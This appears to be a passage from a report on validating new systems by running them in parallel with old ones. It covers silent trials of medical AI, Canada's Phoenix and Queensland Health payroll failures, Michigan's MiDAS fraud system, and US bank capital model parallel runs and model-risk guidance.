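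The downside was that 44 women without cancer had further tests. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar arrangement in a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which scans with high AI scores went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected them.

This approach works for mammograms because the decision can wait a few days. A sepsis warning may be useless after a few hours, so someone would have to review it almost immediately, and the trial would no longer be silent for that patient.

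Acting on a warning can also change the evidence used to judge it. Recalling a woman after a mammogram helps show whether she has cancer, which improves the reference standard. By contrast, if a tool predicts that a patient will deteriorate overnight and a nurse prevents this, the correct prediction looks like a false alarm. Evaluators need to analyse such cases separately.

Researchers who take scans for other purposes have long faced a similar problem when they notice an unexpected tumour. *Ethical framework for the detection, management and communication of incidental findings* argues that they should decide how to handle such findings before a study starts. It lets researchers choose their approach but asks them to justify it on more than cost and convenience. It also notes that ethics committees have required a plan without always specifying what it should contain.

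The plan for a silent trial could name a clinician outside the treating team to review the most serious warnings, and set a deadline for that review. *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research* (Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues, 2020) raises the related question of when researchers who continuously collect participants' data have a duty to monitor it and intervene.

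### Consent

The main direct risk to patients in a fully silent trial is to their privacy. Hospitals can reduce that risk by keeping the data on their own computers, as SickKids did. Hospitals often don't ask each patient for consent. The Zurich team got a waiver from the local ethics committee to use appointment data. Women in the London and Scottish breast screening studies could opt out. In the London study 43 did, and in the Scottish study 93 of the 17,421 who attended did. These low numbers suggest that few women objected strongly, though some may not have noticed that they had a choice.

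*Accommodating quality and service improvement research within existing ethical principles* reports the view that full ethics review places too heavy a burden on low-risk studies of how to improve care. That argument is reasonable for a silent trial of a scheduling tool but less convincing for a tool that looks for cancer, because a woman who learns that an AI is reading her scan may assume someone will tell her if it finds something. A notice to patients should therefore make clear whether anyone will act on the output.

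### Whether silent trials should be compulsory

Lana Tikhomirov, McCradden and colleagues reviewed published silent trials in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, early 2026). They searched PubMed, Web of Science and Scopus for work published between 2015 and 2025. According to the preprint, they identified 891 articles and included 75.

The included studies used many names for the method and gave different reasons for using it. The great majority reported technical measures such as the AUROC. Far fewer checked the tool's output against what clinicians had established about the same patients in the same setting, and the thoroughness of these checks varied widely. The studies also covered relatively little about how staff would interact with the tool or what patients thought of it.

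The SickKids trial did better than most on this last point. Its researchers found that clinicians could get a prediction in under a minute without training. They also surveyed families, and about two-thirds of the 44 who replied supported using AI in their child's care. Others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor or felt they knew too little about it.

McCradden leads CANAIRI, an international group that is developing guidance on silent trials and intends to base it on international consensus. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), the group argues that hospitals could also use silent trials to test data security, workflow and fairness to local patients. It proposes the name "translational trial" for a broader version that would also examine legal, economic and environmental questions.

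McCradden would ultimately like hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before adopting an AI tool, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Her main argument is that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. Regulatory approval doesn't guarantee that a tool will work either. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers found only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

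One objection to requiring silent trials is that they could delay diagnoses. The Scottish study found about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. If a service that screens 20,000 women a year ran an equally good tool silently for a year, about 20 women might be diagnosed later than they could have been. The service would not know beforehand that the tool was that good. It could also avoid much of this harm by releasing the tool's output after the readers had decided.

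Cost is another objection. Kwong and colleagues advise that a silent trial needs enough patients, AI expertise, data storage and a senior clinician who can secure funding. The team in the Scottish study was well supported, but an old software fault kept the mammograms of 4,992 women, 29 per cent of the total, from reaching the AI. The supplier also recommended recalibrating the AI first, but the team lacked the time and could not get through the necessary governance. But a silent trial may save money by eliminating weak tools before an expensive randomised trial, a use that *AI as an intervention* recommends.

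Silent trials are hardest for small hospitals, which may never see enough patients. At the rate in the London study, a service that screens 5,000 women a year would need almost two years to collect 73 cancers, a number Kelly and colleagues considered too small to test for differences in performance. Even at a large specialist hospital, the second SickKids trial included only 28 children with obstructed kidneys.

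A rule could allow for this by separating checks that need outcomes from those that don't. Any hospital can find out within a few weeks whether its data reach the tool in the right format and how many alerts the tool would send. A few dozen scans would have exposed the file-format fault at SickKids, and two weeks were enough to reveal the unsuitable threshold in London. Small hospitals could then pool their accuracy results with others that have similar patients and equipment.

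A mandate would also have no agreed standard to enforce. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (2026) examined 46 sets of guidance on evaluating clinical AI and rated only about one in nine as methodologically rigorous. Until CANAIRI or another body produces a standard, a hospital could satisfy a legal requirement by reporting an AUROC and little else. Even a good standard for silent trials would not fill the gap in the evidence on American devices. To fill it, a regulator would also have to require live comparisons.

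## Payroll and benefits systems: what happened when comparison was cut short

Payroll suits parallel running better than medicine does because a clerk can work out an employee's correct pay within days, while a screening service may wait years to learn which cancers it missed. Yet the governments of Canada and Queensland both launched payroll systems with known defects after little or no comparison with the old systems, which were still working. Michigan's unemployment agency went further and let software determine who had committed fraud.

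### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009, the Canadian government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2018) describes two simultaneous projects led by Public Services and Procurement Canada. The department would install new software called Phoenix across the government and move the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to one centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The government expected to save about C$70 million a year, mainly by cutting about 1,200 posts for pay advisors, the specialists who process pay and correct errors. The new centre would have 460 advisors.

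In spring 2012, IBM, the contractor, estimated that Phoenix would cost C$274 million to build and install, but the government had approved only C$155 million. The executives running the project did not consider asking for more money. Instead, they removed or postponed more than 100 functions, left others untested, reduced the project's staff and shortened the gap between the two waves of the launch from seven months to two. One postponed function was retroactive pay, such as pay owed to an employee who has already spent several weeks standing in for a manager. The executives planned to add the missing functions after every department had moved to Phoenix, and did not recalculate the expected savings.

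The department had identified 984 functions that pay advisors would need when Phoenix launched. The auditors reviewed 111 and found that 30 were missing. About a fifth of the other 81 had failed the department's tests, and the department had not retested them. In total, roughly four in ten of the functions reviewed were missing or had failed. The department never tested Phoenix as a whole, and pay advisors never completed their final tests.

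The department had also planned to pilot Phoenix in a single department while the others stayed on the old system. In June 2015, the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects in critical functions. They did not reschedule it because that would have delayed the launch. The defects were also a reason to delay the launch to 101 departments, but it began eight months after the cancellation.

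The audit records no parallel run at any stage, and the cancelled pilot was not one. Gartner, a consultancy, recommended a parallel run in a report delivered on 11 February 2016, 13 days before the launch. It advised starting with a few departments that had simple pay, and keeping the old system running in case Phoenix went wrong. The auditors added that running both systems to compare their results was recognised practice. The executives did not consider Gartner's advice before launching Phoenix.

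By then, the Miramichi centre could hardly have followed it. Many experienced advisors had not moved there, and by July 2015 their replacements could each handle only about 150 employees' files. Advisors had averaged 184 before the move, and the department had expected 200 after it. The centre could therefore handle about 69,000 of the 92,000 files it already had. It would have needed more than 600 advisors just to keep up on the old system, without comparing any payslips. The department nevertheless sent it another 92,000 files and expected each advisor to handle 400 with Phoenix.

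In January 2016, the department's representatives told senior officials that postponing the launch was risky, partly because they lacked the money and advisors to keep the old system going. The department had cut the advisors' posts before it knew whether Phoenix worked, and now cited the cuts as a reason to launch. A comparison might still have been possible in the 55 departments and agencies outside the Miramichi centre, which had kept about 800 advisors. The auditors thought the executives should at least have checked whether the Miramichi advisors could each handle 200 files on the old system before assuming that Phoenix would double their output.

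Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies on 24 February 2016 and in the other 67 on 21 April. The department had finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before the first launch and had not tested it. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problem.

About 30 per cent of employees had errors in their pay on 6 April 2016, and about 51 per cent did a year later. By June 2017, overpayments and underpayments totalled more than C$520 million, and over 494,500 pay requests were waiting. The software caused only part of this, since the queue had begun to grow when the department centralised the work. Comparing only the two systems' calculations would have missed the rest.

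### Queensland Health's payroll

Queensland Health, which runs the Australian state's public hospitals, paid about 78,000 people every fortnight. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems governance and control* (2010), their pay depended on 13 awards (legally binding sets of pay and conditions), more than 200 allowances and over 24,000 combinations of rules. The department had used a payroll system called LATTICE since 1997, but its supplier was due to stop supporting it in 2008. CorpTech, the state's information technology agency, hired IBM to replace it with payroll software from SAP and a rostering program called WorkBrain. The project should have taken eight months but took 26.

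In their reply to the auditors, the officials responsible said they had run a parallel test on 10 per cent of employees, about 7,800 people, but they did not give the result. SAP had recommended a full parallel pay run, according to Delimiter's *Woeful scope definition caused Qld payroll disaster* (2010).

A 10 per cent sample is large enough to reveal common faults but not most rare ones. If the 24,000 combinations of rules were spread evenly over the workforce, each would apply to about three people, and a random tenth of employees would miss more than 70 per cent of the combinations. In reality, some combinations must have been much more common than others, so the sample would have covered most people's ordinary pay but left out many unusual cases.

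Richard Chesterman, a retired judge, later led a public inquiry into the failure of Queensland Health's payroll system. In the inquiry's report, *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (2013), David Manfield, who gave evidence on the project's risk management, points out that its managers decided early against a full parallel test. They did not reconsider when defects began to accumulate.

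The system had many defects, which gave decision-makers reason to reconsider. Brett Cowan, who ran the acceptance tests to check whether the system met its users' needs, covered only about 60 per cent of the planned scenarios. He warned that the remaining 40 per cent probably contained more faults. He was astonished that developers had spent a year changing the software without repeating a comprehensive system test. Any comparison made before those changes would have tested a different version from the one Queensland Health launched.

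The system had not met the criteria for leaving acceptance testing, but in January 2010 the project board decided to let it through. A change to the contract then deemed it to have passed, and allowed the second most serious class of defect to remain if there was a plan for managing it. Managers had made a similar concession in late 2008, when IBM was supposed to show that one stage of the pay run could finish within six hours. That stage took more than ten, but a committee recommended letting the project continue.

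The board approved the launch by telephone on the morning of 14 March 2010. Its members mainly feared that LATTICE, the existing payroll system, would collapse and leave everyone unpaid. One member also said that each month of delay could cost A$1 million, and the project's staff were exhausted, according to a risk assessment. The officials told the auditors that an independent consultant had considered launching less risky than continuing with LATTICE.

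But LATTICE still worked. Philip Hood, whose team at CorpTech had been supporting it without the supplier, told the inquiry that the team would have continued if the launch had been postponed. Janette Jones, another official with long experience of the payroll, thought LATTICE could have lasted six more months, though she expected the new system to need up to two years. Both considered a failure of LATTICE a serious risk, and adding new pay agreements to it was becoming difficult. Chesterman accepted that the risk might have been high, but still concluded that any rational assessment would have led to postponing the launch and arranging more support for LATTICE.

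The fear that LATTICE would collapse was also a reason to do a full parallel run. If LATTICE had failed during the run, Queensland Health could have used the new system's results, faults included, as an emergency payroll. LATTICE would have kept paying everyone as usual if the new system had failed. The board's decision to switch over completely protected staff from a LATTICE failure but exposed them to a failure of the new system.

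The plan allowed a rollback to LATTICE only until the new system produced its first pay, so the option expired just before employees could see what the new system would pay them. WorkBrain ran slowly, which left clerks less time to make corrections and added to the backlog. The new system paid many employees too much or too little, and others nothing. Queensland Health dismissed two senior executives over the decision to launch, and the estimated cost of repairing and running the system later reached about A$1.2 billion over eight years.

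### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The Canadian and Queensland systems calculated pay under rules that were at least partly written down. Michigan's unemployment agency used its US$47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) for a more difficult job, deciding whether benefit claimants had committed fraud. A year before installing it, the agency laid off 400 full-time and part-time employees, a third of its workforce, according to Bridge Michigan.

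MiDAS ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, as Government Technology reports, and some of the cases it decided dated back to 2007. It flagged 53,633 cases as fraud over roughly that period, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

Reviewers first examined 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 93 per cent of the decisions were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported. They then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017, they had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 47.5 per cent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

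The 93 per cent figure therefore applies only to the fully automated decisions, not to everything MiDAS flagged. If reviewers overturned the remaining cases at the same rate, the total would be about 34,000 wrong findings. In an explainer on the US$20 million settlement, the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives a higher figure of about 40,000 people wrongly accused. They had waited nearly nine years for the money.

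In the second group of cases, 72 per cent of the reversals involved wages that the agency had originally averaged over a quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks, truthfully reporting no earnings. If the agency spreads her wages evenly over the quarter, she appears to have earned $500 in every week of her claim and to have misreported her earnings.

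A small blind comparison should have exposed errors on this scale. MiDAS made about 1,000 fully automated findings a month. If caseworkers had independently investigated 20 from the first month, and the error rate was already 93 per cent, they could have expected to reject 18 or 19. The checks would have taken a few days, even for an agency that had lost a third of its staff.

To catch the system's errors, though, caseworkers would have needed to ask employers for weekly pay records. Staff had been involved in every case in the second group, yet wages averaged over a quarter still led to thousands of findings that the agency later reversed. Caseworkers who relied on the same averages would probably have agreed with MiDAS, making it look accurate.

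Michigan's remedy was a new law that prevents the agency from finding fraud without human verification, according to another Associated Press (2017) report. Staff involvement may be why reviewers reversed fewer decisions in the second group, although the two groups may also have contained different kinds of case. Even with staff involved, nearly half the findings reviewed were wrong, so the law will protect claimants only if the person verifying a finding checks the evidence behind it.

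### Which faults a parallel period would have caught

A full parallel run would have caught some of these faults almost automatically. Others would have appeared only if the organisation had also reproduced its normal workload and deadlines, or rechecked the original evidence.

| Fault | Would a full parallel run have shown it? |
|---|---|
| Phoenix could not process retroactive pay | Yes, as soon as the old system paid some |
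| Data errors in the transfer to Phoenix put hundreds of people's pay at risk | Yes, if the run used the transferred data |
| IBM left out pay rules that Queensland Health had not described to it | Yes, wherever the old process applied them |
| Queensland's pay run was too slow | Only at full volume and against the real deadline |
| Miramichi's advisors could not keep up | Only if they handled live requests in Phoenix |
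| Michigan's agency averaged wages over a quarter | Only if caseworkers obtained weekly records |

The missing pay rules show how a comparison can find errors that ordinary testing misses. An IBM manager told Chesterman's inquiry that the system would not apply a rule in an award if Queensland Health had not told IBM about it. Testers who work from the requirements given to IBM can't find a rule missing from them, but a comparison with the old payroll can reveal it if the old payroll applies the rule.

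The last three faults are harder because they involve people's work as well as the software. The Queensland Audit Office found that the department had introduced a new fax server and reallocated payroll duties at the same time as it introduced the new system, without checking whether the new procedures worked in practice. If technicians had copied the old system's finished timesheets into the new one, every payslip might have matched even though the clerks could not enter the next fortnight's timesheets quickly enough.

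More evidence might not have stopped either payroll launch. The executives in Canada knew that Phoenix lacked important functions and had failed tests, and Queensland's board had Cowan's warnings. A parallel run would have shown them how many people would be paid wrongly and by how much, which is harder to dismiss than a list of technical defects. But Queensland's board was able to rewrite the criteria for acceptance testing, and it could probably have rewritten the criteria for ending a parallel run too.

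Even so, during a parallel run officials could have argued about how much the errors mattered while the old system kept paying people. In both cases they argued after the launch, when employees were already waiting for their money.

### Replacing Phoenix with Dayforce

Canada is now preparing to replace Phoenix with a commercial system called Dayforce. *Modernizing the Pay System*, a March 2026 audit by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, concludes that the government is managing the project in a way that can produce accurate and timely pay, and still has time to deal with new risks. Planning is due to continue until June 2027. The preliminary cost estimate is more than C$4.2 billion, which leaves out important costs of moving departments to the new system.

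On 30 September 2025, the pay centre had a backlog of 233,653 transactions, affecting 133,619 employees. About two-thirds were more than a year old, and 7 per cent were more than six years old. The backlog had fallen by nearly 73,000 in six months. At that pace, the centre would clear the rest in about 19 months, by spring 2027, but the oldest cases may well be the hardest. The auditors warn that any errors left in the records could carry over into Dayforce.

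In January 2026, the government shortened the schedule for the move from Phoenix to Dayforce by about three years, partly to avoid the cost and complexity of running two pay systems for several years. Under the longer schedule, some departments would have been on Phoenix while others were on Dayforce, so the overlap alone would not have produced two results for the same employee. The auditors' summary doesn't mention any plan for a parallel run.

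There should be time for a parallel run. The original plan was to replace Phoenix by 2034, so the shorter schedule implies a finish in about 2031. The supplier could end support for Phoenix as early as 2036, which would leave a margin of about five years. Queensland's board believed it had no such margin with LATTICE.

A larger difficulty is that Phoenix's own errors make it a poor baseline for comparison. Suppose Phoenix pays 3,000 of 10,000 employees incorrectly, Dayforce pays 200 incorrectly, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. The systems would disagree on about 3,140 payslips, but Dayforce would be wrong on only 200 of them. Investigating every disagreement would take about 785 hours at 15 minutes each. If the old system were wrong on only 100 payslips, investigators could find the same 200 Dayforce errors in about 75 hours.

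If an error such as a wrong salary grade carried over into Dayforce, both systems would produce the same wrong amount. A parallel run could therefore show thousands of disagreements that are not evidence of faults in Dayforce, while missing some of the most important errors.

The government could limit the comparison to employees with no outstanding transactions. This would be much quicker, but many of those employees probably have simple and stable pay. Phoenix struggled with people who changed jobs, took on temporary duties or were owed money from earlier months, so a comparison that left them out would be too easy. The government could have experienced advisors independently recalculate pay for a sample of these people, but it needs the same advisors to clear the backlog.

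Clearing the backlog in the departments that will move first makes the comparison easier, because a parallel run there would start from cleaner records. Between April and September 2025, the backlog fell by 61 per cent at Shared Services Canada, which provides the government's computer services, by 44 per cent at Public Services and Procurement Canada, and by 21 per cent elsewhere. The first two departments are due to have no backlog by 1 April 2027. Success with their employees might not guarantee success in departments with more complicated shifts and allowances.

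Complicated pay rules may still cause problems. One lesson the government drew from Phoenix was to simplify its rules before launching another system, but it has not yet agreed simpler ones with the unions. It is therefore building extra software so that Dayforce can apply the existing rules, at an estimated cost of at least C$4 million a year. Those additions deserve particular attention in a comparison, because other employers' experience with Dayforce provides little evidence of how well they will work.

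### Successful migrations and the bias in the record

General Electric's 1956 social security reports, which matched on tape and on paper, are a modest example of a successful migration. The company had advantages that Canada and Queensland lacked. Listing what employees had earned was much simpler than calculating their pay, and the staff who prepared the paper reports were still doing so. The tax authority also decided when to stop the comparison, so the managers of the computer project could not end it to save money or meet a deadline.

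Three large failures and one small success are weak evidence of how often such projects succeed, because failures are better documented. Governments hold inquiries when thousands of people go unpaid, but nobody has much reason to publish a detailed account of how an office tested a payroll that works. Most successes, with or without a parallel run, are therefore hard to find.

Counting failed payroll projects can easily lead to the wrong conclusion about parallel runs. Suppose 100 organisations replace their payroll systems. Eighty skip a full parallel run, 20 complete one, and a tenth of each group fails. Eight of the ten failures will be projects that skipped the run. Someone who reads only the inquiries into those failures might conclude that skipping it is dangerous, although in this example it makes no difference. To measure the benefit of a parallel run, a researcher would also need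 to know how many projects in each group succeeded.

Chesterman also judged the decision to launch in hindsight, when he knew which warnings had proved correct. Large projects often have open defects and worried staff, and some presumably turn out well. That is less of an excuse for the decision in Queensland, because the system had failed criteria that the project had set in advance.

The two payroll failures also shared other causes. Both governments were centralising administrative work while they replaced the software, as part of a wider effort to save money. Chesterman cites a 2011 report by Western Australia's economic regulator, which found that no Australian government had fully succeeded with a shared-services project. The regulator recommended dismantling Western Australia's own, which had cost A$401 million and saved very little. Some of these projects might have failed even after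 a long and careful comparison.

The individual faults are better evidence for parallel running than the number of failures is. Phoenix could not process retroactive pay, and comparing its results with those of a system that could handle it would have shown which employees were about to lose money. This holds even if most organisations that skip a parallel run come to no harm.

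## Banks: a parallel run required by law

The law requires the largest American banks to complete a parallel run before they use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. A government supervisor decides when a bank has completed the run. Unlike the officials in charge of the Canadian and Queensland payroll projects, the banks cannot cancel the comparison or relax the criteria for passing it.

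A bank's capital is mostly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders suffer any. Banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. Under the standard calculation, the regulations assign the risk weights, and an ordinary business loan counts at its full value. Under the "advanced approaches", the bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default and how much the bank would lose, and a formula in the regulations turns those estimates into a capital requirement.

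For $100 million of business loans and a minimum capital requirement of 8 per cent, the standard calculation requires $8 million of capital. If the bank's model estimates a 1 per cent chance of default within a year, the formula requires about $7.8 million. At 0.5 per cent, it requires about $5.9 million. Both formula figures assume that the bank loses 45 per cent of each defaulted loan and that the loans have two and a half years left to run. Halving a single estimate cuts the requirement by about a quarter, so supervisors have good reason to examine the model before the bank relies on it.

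### From a written plan to the supervisor's approval

eCFR's *§ 3.121 Qualification process*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, contains the rule for banks supervised by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). A bank has six months from the date it becomes subject to the rule to adopt a written plan. The plan must name a date for starting to use the models, normally within 36 months. It has to cover every portfolio and subsidiary, justify any that the bank wants to leave out, identify where current practice falls short and show that the bank has budgeted for the work. The board of directors must approve the plan, and the bank sends it to the OCC, with the minutes of the board's approval, at least 60 days before the run begins.

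During the run, the bank calculates its capital ratios both ways and reports them every quarter. Only the standard calculation determines the minimum, so a model that underestimates risk cannot reduce the capital the bank has to hold. The run lasts at least four consecutive calendar quarters, during which the bank must meet all the qualification requirements "to the satisfaction of the OCC". Before approving the models, the OCC also checks that the bank has an adequate process for continuing to meet those requirements.

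The parallel run must last at least four quarters. The OCC's *Interagency Statement*, which explains how supervisors would apply the original 2007 rule, allows them to reject any quarter in which a bank falls short. Because the four satisfactory quarters must be consecutive, a bank that fails in its third quarter cannot finish before the end of its seventh. The supervisor also sees the failed quarters, so a bank cannot hide them by starting again.

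According to the statement, banks must use the run to show that their systems work, "subject to only minor modifications and adjustments". A bank needs only an approved plan to formally begin, but the agencies advise it to wait until it expects to comply for the whole period. This is close to Gleason's view that debugging is part of preparing a system.

The rule does not specify how closely the two calculations must agree. Such a requirement would make little sense, because the standard weights are crude and the models are meant to produce different ones. A payroll clerk can settle a discrepancy by checking the employee's contract, but no document states how much capital a bank really needs. The gap between the two results shows how much the requirement would change, but not which result is better.

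The supervisor therefore has to judge the data, methods and controls behind the models. This lets it hold back a bank whose figures look reasonable but rest on poor data. This also makes the standard hard for outsiders to check, especially because reports on the new calculation stay confidential during the run.

### How long the banks took

The original rule took effect on 1 April 2008. Banks already covered by the rule had until October 2008 to adopt their plans and until April 2011 to start using the new calculation, unless their supervisor gave them longer. To meet the 2011 deadline, a bank had to begin its parallel run by April 2010.

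The first approvals came on 21 February 2014. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies permit certain banking organizations to begin using advanced approaches framework* (2014) names eight holding companies, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, which would use the models from the second quarter of that year. That was six years after the rule took effect and three years after the original deadline. Bank of America's approval came in September 2015, for use from the fourth quarter, according to A&O Shearman's *US Banking Agencies Approve Bank of America to Begin Using Advanced Approaches* (2015).

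These dates do not show how much of the delay came from banks starting late and how much from supervisors rejecting quarters. The agencies were also rewriting the capital rules during those years. Even so, a bank that budgeted for 12 months of double work between the 2008 rule and approval could have badly underestimated the time needed.

### What four quarters reveal about a recession

Loan losses peak in recessions, and a four-quarter parallel run will usually miss those peaks. Suppose 0.5 per cent of a bank's business borrowers default in an ordinary year and 5.5 per cent in a recession year, which comes once in ten years. The long-run average is 1 per cent a year. The bank has 10,000 business loans and tests two models, one predicting a default rate of 0.5 per cent and the other 1 per cent.

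In an ordinary year, 50 borrowers default. The first model predicted 50 and the second predicted 100, so the first appears more accurate, even though the second correctly predicts the long-run average. Choosing the first would also cut the bank's capital requirement by a quarter, as in the earlier example. When the recession comes, 550 borrowers default, which would cost the bank about $2.5 million for every $100 million lent. The capital required under either model would cover that loss, but the first would leave the bank with less capital for a deeper recession.

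If recession years arrive at random, a one-year parallel run has a 90 per cent chance of missing one. Adding loans does not help much, because they all go through the same economy and are not independent cases. The American recession ended in June 2009, so any of the nine banks that began its run after that date finished it without going through a recession.

To deal with this, the capital rule also requires banks to estimate risk from historical data that include a downturn, or to adjust their estimates if the data do not. In their joint guidance on models of all kinds, the OCC and the Federal Reserve also recommend back-testing, in which a bank compares a model's forecasts with what happened in a period that its developers did not use to build it (OCC, 2011). A bank whose records contain only one severe recession can't use that recession both to build the model and to test it.

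For models that predict several years ahead, the guidance suggests watching for early warning signs. A bank might check whether the borrowers the model rated as risky are the ones missing payments in the first few months. The OCC cautions that such checks do not replace a back-test. It also considers validation especially important when economic conditions are good, because loss estimates can then become too optimistic.

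### Two calculations after approval

The agencies originally intended to phase out the standard calculation gradually. After the parallel run, a bank would pass through three periods in which a floor, set as a percentage of the standard result, limited how far the models could lower its requirement. For a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard calculation and $80 billion under its models, the stages would have been:

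| Stage | Risk-weighted assets that count | Capital required at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel run | $100 billion | $8.0 billion |
| First floor period (95%) | $95 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Second floor period (90%) | $90 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Third floor period (85%) | $85 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Models alone | $80 billion | $6.4 billion |

Each floor period was to last at least four quarters, and the bank needed its supervisor's approval to move on. The bank would therefore have spent at least four years calculating both ways before relying on its models alone. The agencies planned to publish a study of the whole framework after 2010. If the study found a serious deficiency that supervisors could not address under their existing powers, no bank could leave the last floor period until the agencies had changed the rule to correct it. A supervisor that disagreed with the finding could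 let a bank proceed, but had to explain its reasons publicly.

By the time the first banks qualified, the agencies had given up the plan to let them rely on the models alone. Under rules that regulators finalised in July 2013, the eight banks had to meet the minimum ratios under both calculations, so the stricter result binds. If the bank in the table has $10 billion of capital, its ratio is 10 per cent under the standard calculation and 12.5 per cent under its models, and the 10 per cent is the one that counts. If its models instead produced $110 billion of risk-weighted assets, the models' ratio of 9.1 per cent would count.

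Approved models could therefore raise a bank's requirement but never lower it below the standard result. This protects the public from models that are too optimistic. But a bank pays for two calculations and may gain nothing from making its models more accurate. When the standard result is clearly stricter, an error in the models doesn't change the requirement, so people have less reason to look for it.

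### The proposal to abandon the models

On 19 March 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed to end the dual calculation. Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026) describes a single "expanded risk-based approach" for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, which would use standardised methods. The proposal would abolish the advanced approaches, which cover credit and operational risk, and these banks would also stop using the present standard calculation, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). (Operational risk is the risk of loss from failures such as fraud or a computer breakdown.)

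Regulators had already tried to change the framework with a proposal in 2023. Haas, Aguggia and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, write that it was widely criticised for requiring more capital than the international standards did. The Federal Reserve had estimated that the proposal would raise the main capital requirement by 16 per cent for affected bank holding companies.

On 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified that she expected to finalise the new rule shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. A lawsuit over the proposal accuses Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of large banks to manipulate the rules. The Federal Reserve has asked the court to dismiss the suit as premature because the rules are still pending, as Perera reported in *Fed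 Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (2026).

If the agencies do abolish the models, the banks should find it easier to stop using them than most organisations would. They still produce the standard figures every quarter, so they have current data, working software and staff who know the procedure. The insurer Crown Life, by contrast, expected to cut the clerks it would have needed to go back to its old process.

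Two differences limit the comparison. The banks would move to a new standard method instead of returning to the old one, so they would still have to build and test something. More importantly, the old process here is a formula, which gives the same answer after ten years of disuse if somebody supplies the data. A loan officer who has not assessed an application for ten years may have lost much of the skill. To keep loan officers equally ready, a bank would have to continue paying them to decide applications. The capital rule is good evidence that an organisation can stay able to return to its old process by never stopping it, but not that it can do so after a four-quarter run followed by cutover, because these banks never stopped the standard calculation.

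### Testing a changed model against the old one

Banks keep changing their models after approval. Under the agencies' statement, a bank must notify its supervisor when a change would materially alter its risk-weighted assets, but the statement does not require another four-quarter run. The 2011 guidance, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7, described a method called parallel outcomes analysis for checking such changes.

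The bank runs the original and adjusted models on the same cases and compares both sets of forecasts with what happened. For example, if the original model predicts 120 defaults among 10,000 loans, the adjusted model predicts 90, and the actual number is 100, the adjusted model is closer on the total. The bank should also check whether each model gave higher risk scores to the borrowers who defaulted, because a model can predict the right number of defaults and still be poor at identifying who will default. Under the guidance, an adjusted model that does not outperform the original probably needs further changes, or even a complete redesign, before it replaces the original.

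This comparison has an advantage over the parallel run for capital because the bank judges both models against real events rather than each other. According to the guidance, banks also should not take too much comfort from two models agreeing. But the bank has to wait for outcomes, and it never observes them for loans it refused.

Parallel outcomes analysis compares one model with another, so it doesn't show whether staff would do better. The 2011 guidance partly filled this gap by recommending that banks record every override, meaning a case in which staff set aside the model's output, and track how those cases turn out. Suppose loan officers approve 120 applications that a model would refuse. If only 4 of those borrowers default, when the model predicted 12, the officers probably have relevant information that the model doesn't use. Overrides that consistently improve the results are often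 a sign that the model needs revision.

The officers saw the model's output before deciding, so their decisions were not independent of it. The evidence is also incomplete because the 80 refused applicants have no outcomes. The small-loan company that D'Amour advised had the same gap when it compared a new system with its loan officers.

Models and investigators should be easier to compare in fraud detection. When they disagree about a card payment, the bank can usually phone the customer to ask whether it was genuine, even if the bank blocked it. This works less well for scams, because a customer who has been tricked into sending money may insist that the payment is genuine.

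### The revised guidance of 2026

In April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a new document, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the general advice to compare a model's output with real outcomes, but it drops the passage on parallel outcomes analysis. Several other changes also affect how banks compare models with each other or with their staff:

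| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted models | Test the original and adjusted versions against outcomes | Test a model against outcomes, with no separate comparison of versions |
| Use before validation | Possible where validation is not feasible, for example because data are scarce | Also possible in other circumstances, such as an urgent business need |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Frequency varies with the model |
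| Staff overrides | Analyse the reasons and track the results | No mention in the advice on monitoring |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The 2011 document was also guidance, so the agencies did not repeal a legal duty when they dropped a passage from it.

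The agencies cite 15 years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. They want banks to match their effort to the risk of each model and the complexity of their business. Protiviti (2026), a consultancy, argues that banks with an effective risk-based approach can focus better on the most important risks. This is a reasonable aim, since a model that forecasts demand for cash machines needs less scrutiny than one that sets credit limits for millions of people.

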